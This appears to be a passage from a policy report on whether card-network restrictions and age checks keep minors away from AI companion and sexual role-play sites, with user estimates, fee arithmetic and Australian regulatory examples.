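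The developers' accounts show that some users moved after Character.AI's restrictions, but not how many. Character.AI's estimate implied that it had about two million monthly users under 18. Even if all of OpenCharacter's 100,000 users had been displaced minors, they would have been only 5% of that number. Other sites will have taken in some minors too, but the developers had reason to exaggerate their success.

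Some teenagers may not look for another companion site. McStay argues that most teenagers who want a confidant already use ChatGPT. Blocking romantic companions would not affect that use, and a payment firm could hardly treat ChatGPT as an adult business just because some teenagers confide in it.

### Whether making it harder still helps

A measure can be worthwhile even if many people get around it. Brown and colleagues found that 21% of the time spent on complying sites stopped altogether, even though free alternatives were easy to reach. Sexual companion sites may be more sensitive to obstacles because their visitors return only about three times a month. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, objected to stronger age checks, telling the Bureau that they would drive users away.

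Card-network fees could close some very small sites. At its current rate, Seewa would earn roughly $1,200 in a year. If it had to register as an adult seller and its acquirer passed on Visa's $950 fee and Mastercard's $500 fee, it would owe $1,450, more than it would earn. Campo could close the site, register it under an ordinary code or stop charging. With about eight subscribers, Seewa is far too small to reach Visa's limit on disputes.

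The number of banks willing to serve the trade matters more than the fees, but it is hard to judge from the number of processors that advertise to adult businesses. Processors rely on acquiring banks, so ten processors might depend on the same two banks, and a seller that both banks refused could not open an account through any of the ten. Some processors might also accept film studios but refuse AI-generated sexual content or new sites with almost no sales. A count of the acquiring banks that Visa has approved for adult content would be more useful, though it would still include banks that accept very few new sellers.

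Civitai's experience suggests that a site's options can be limited. It held talks with specialist payment firms, but five months later its main site still did not accept cards. A smaller service that brought a bank only risk might do worse, unless it hid the nature of its business.

As with Character.AI, these obstacles mainly affect people who pay. If every card network dropped HereHaven, a 16-year-old could keep using its free messages as long as Colley could afford to run the site without subscribers.

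Pressure on the services has already changed what Australians can use. After questions from the regulator, eSafety, Chub AI withdrew from the country and Nomi promised further age checks. In a survey that eSafety cites, 0.4% of children aged 10 to 17 had ever used Chub AI, compared with 5% for Character.AI, the best-known service. Out of about 2.5 million children, that is roughly 10,000 and 125,000. Restrictions on Character.AI could therefore reach many more children than the loss of Chub AI, provided that most of them do not move to another service.

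Chai ended free access to companion chat in Australia and now requires a subscription, a change eSafety welcomed. Because users must now pay, payment firms can block the sale, and children with no way to pay are shut out, though a teenager with a debit card might still be able to subscribe.
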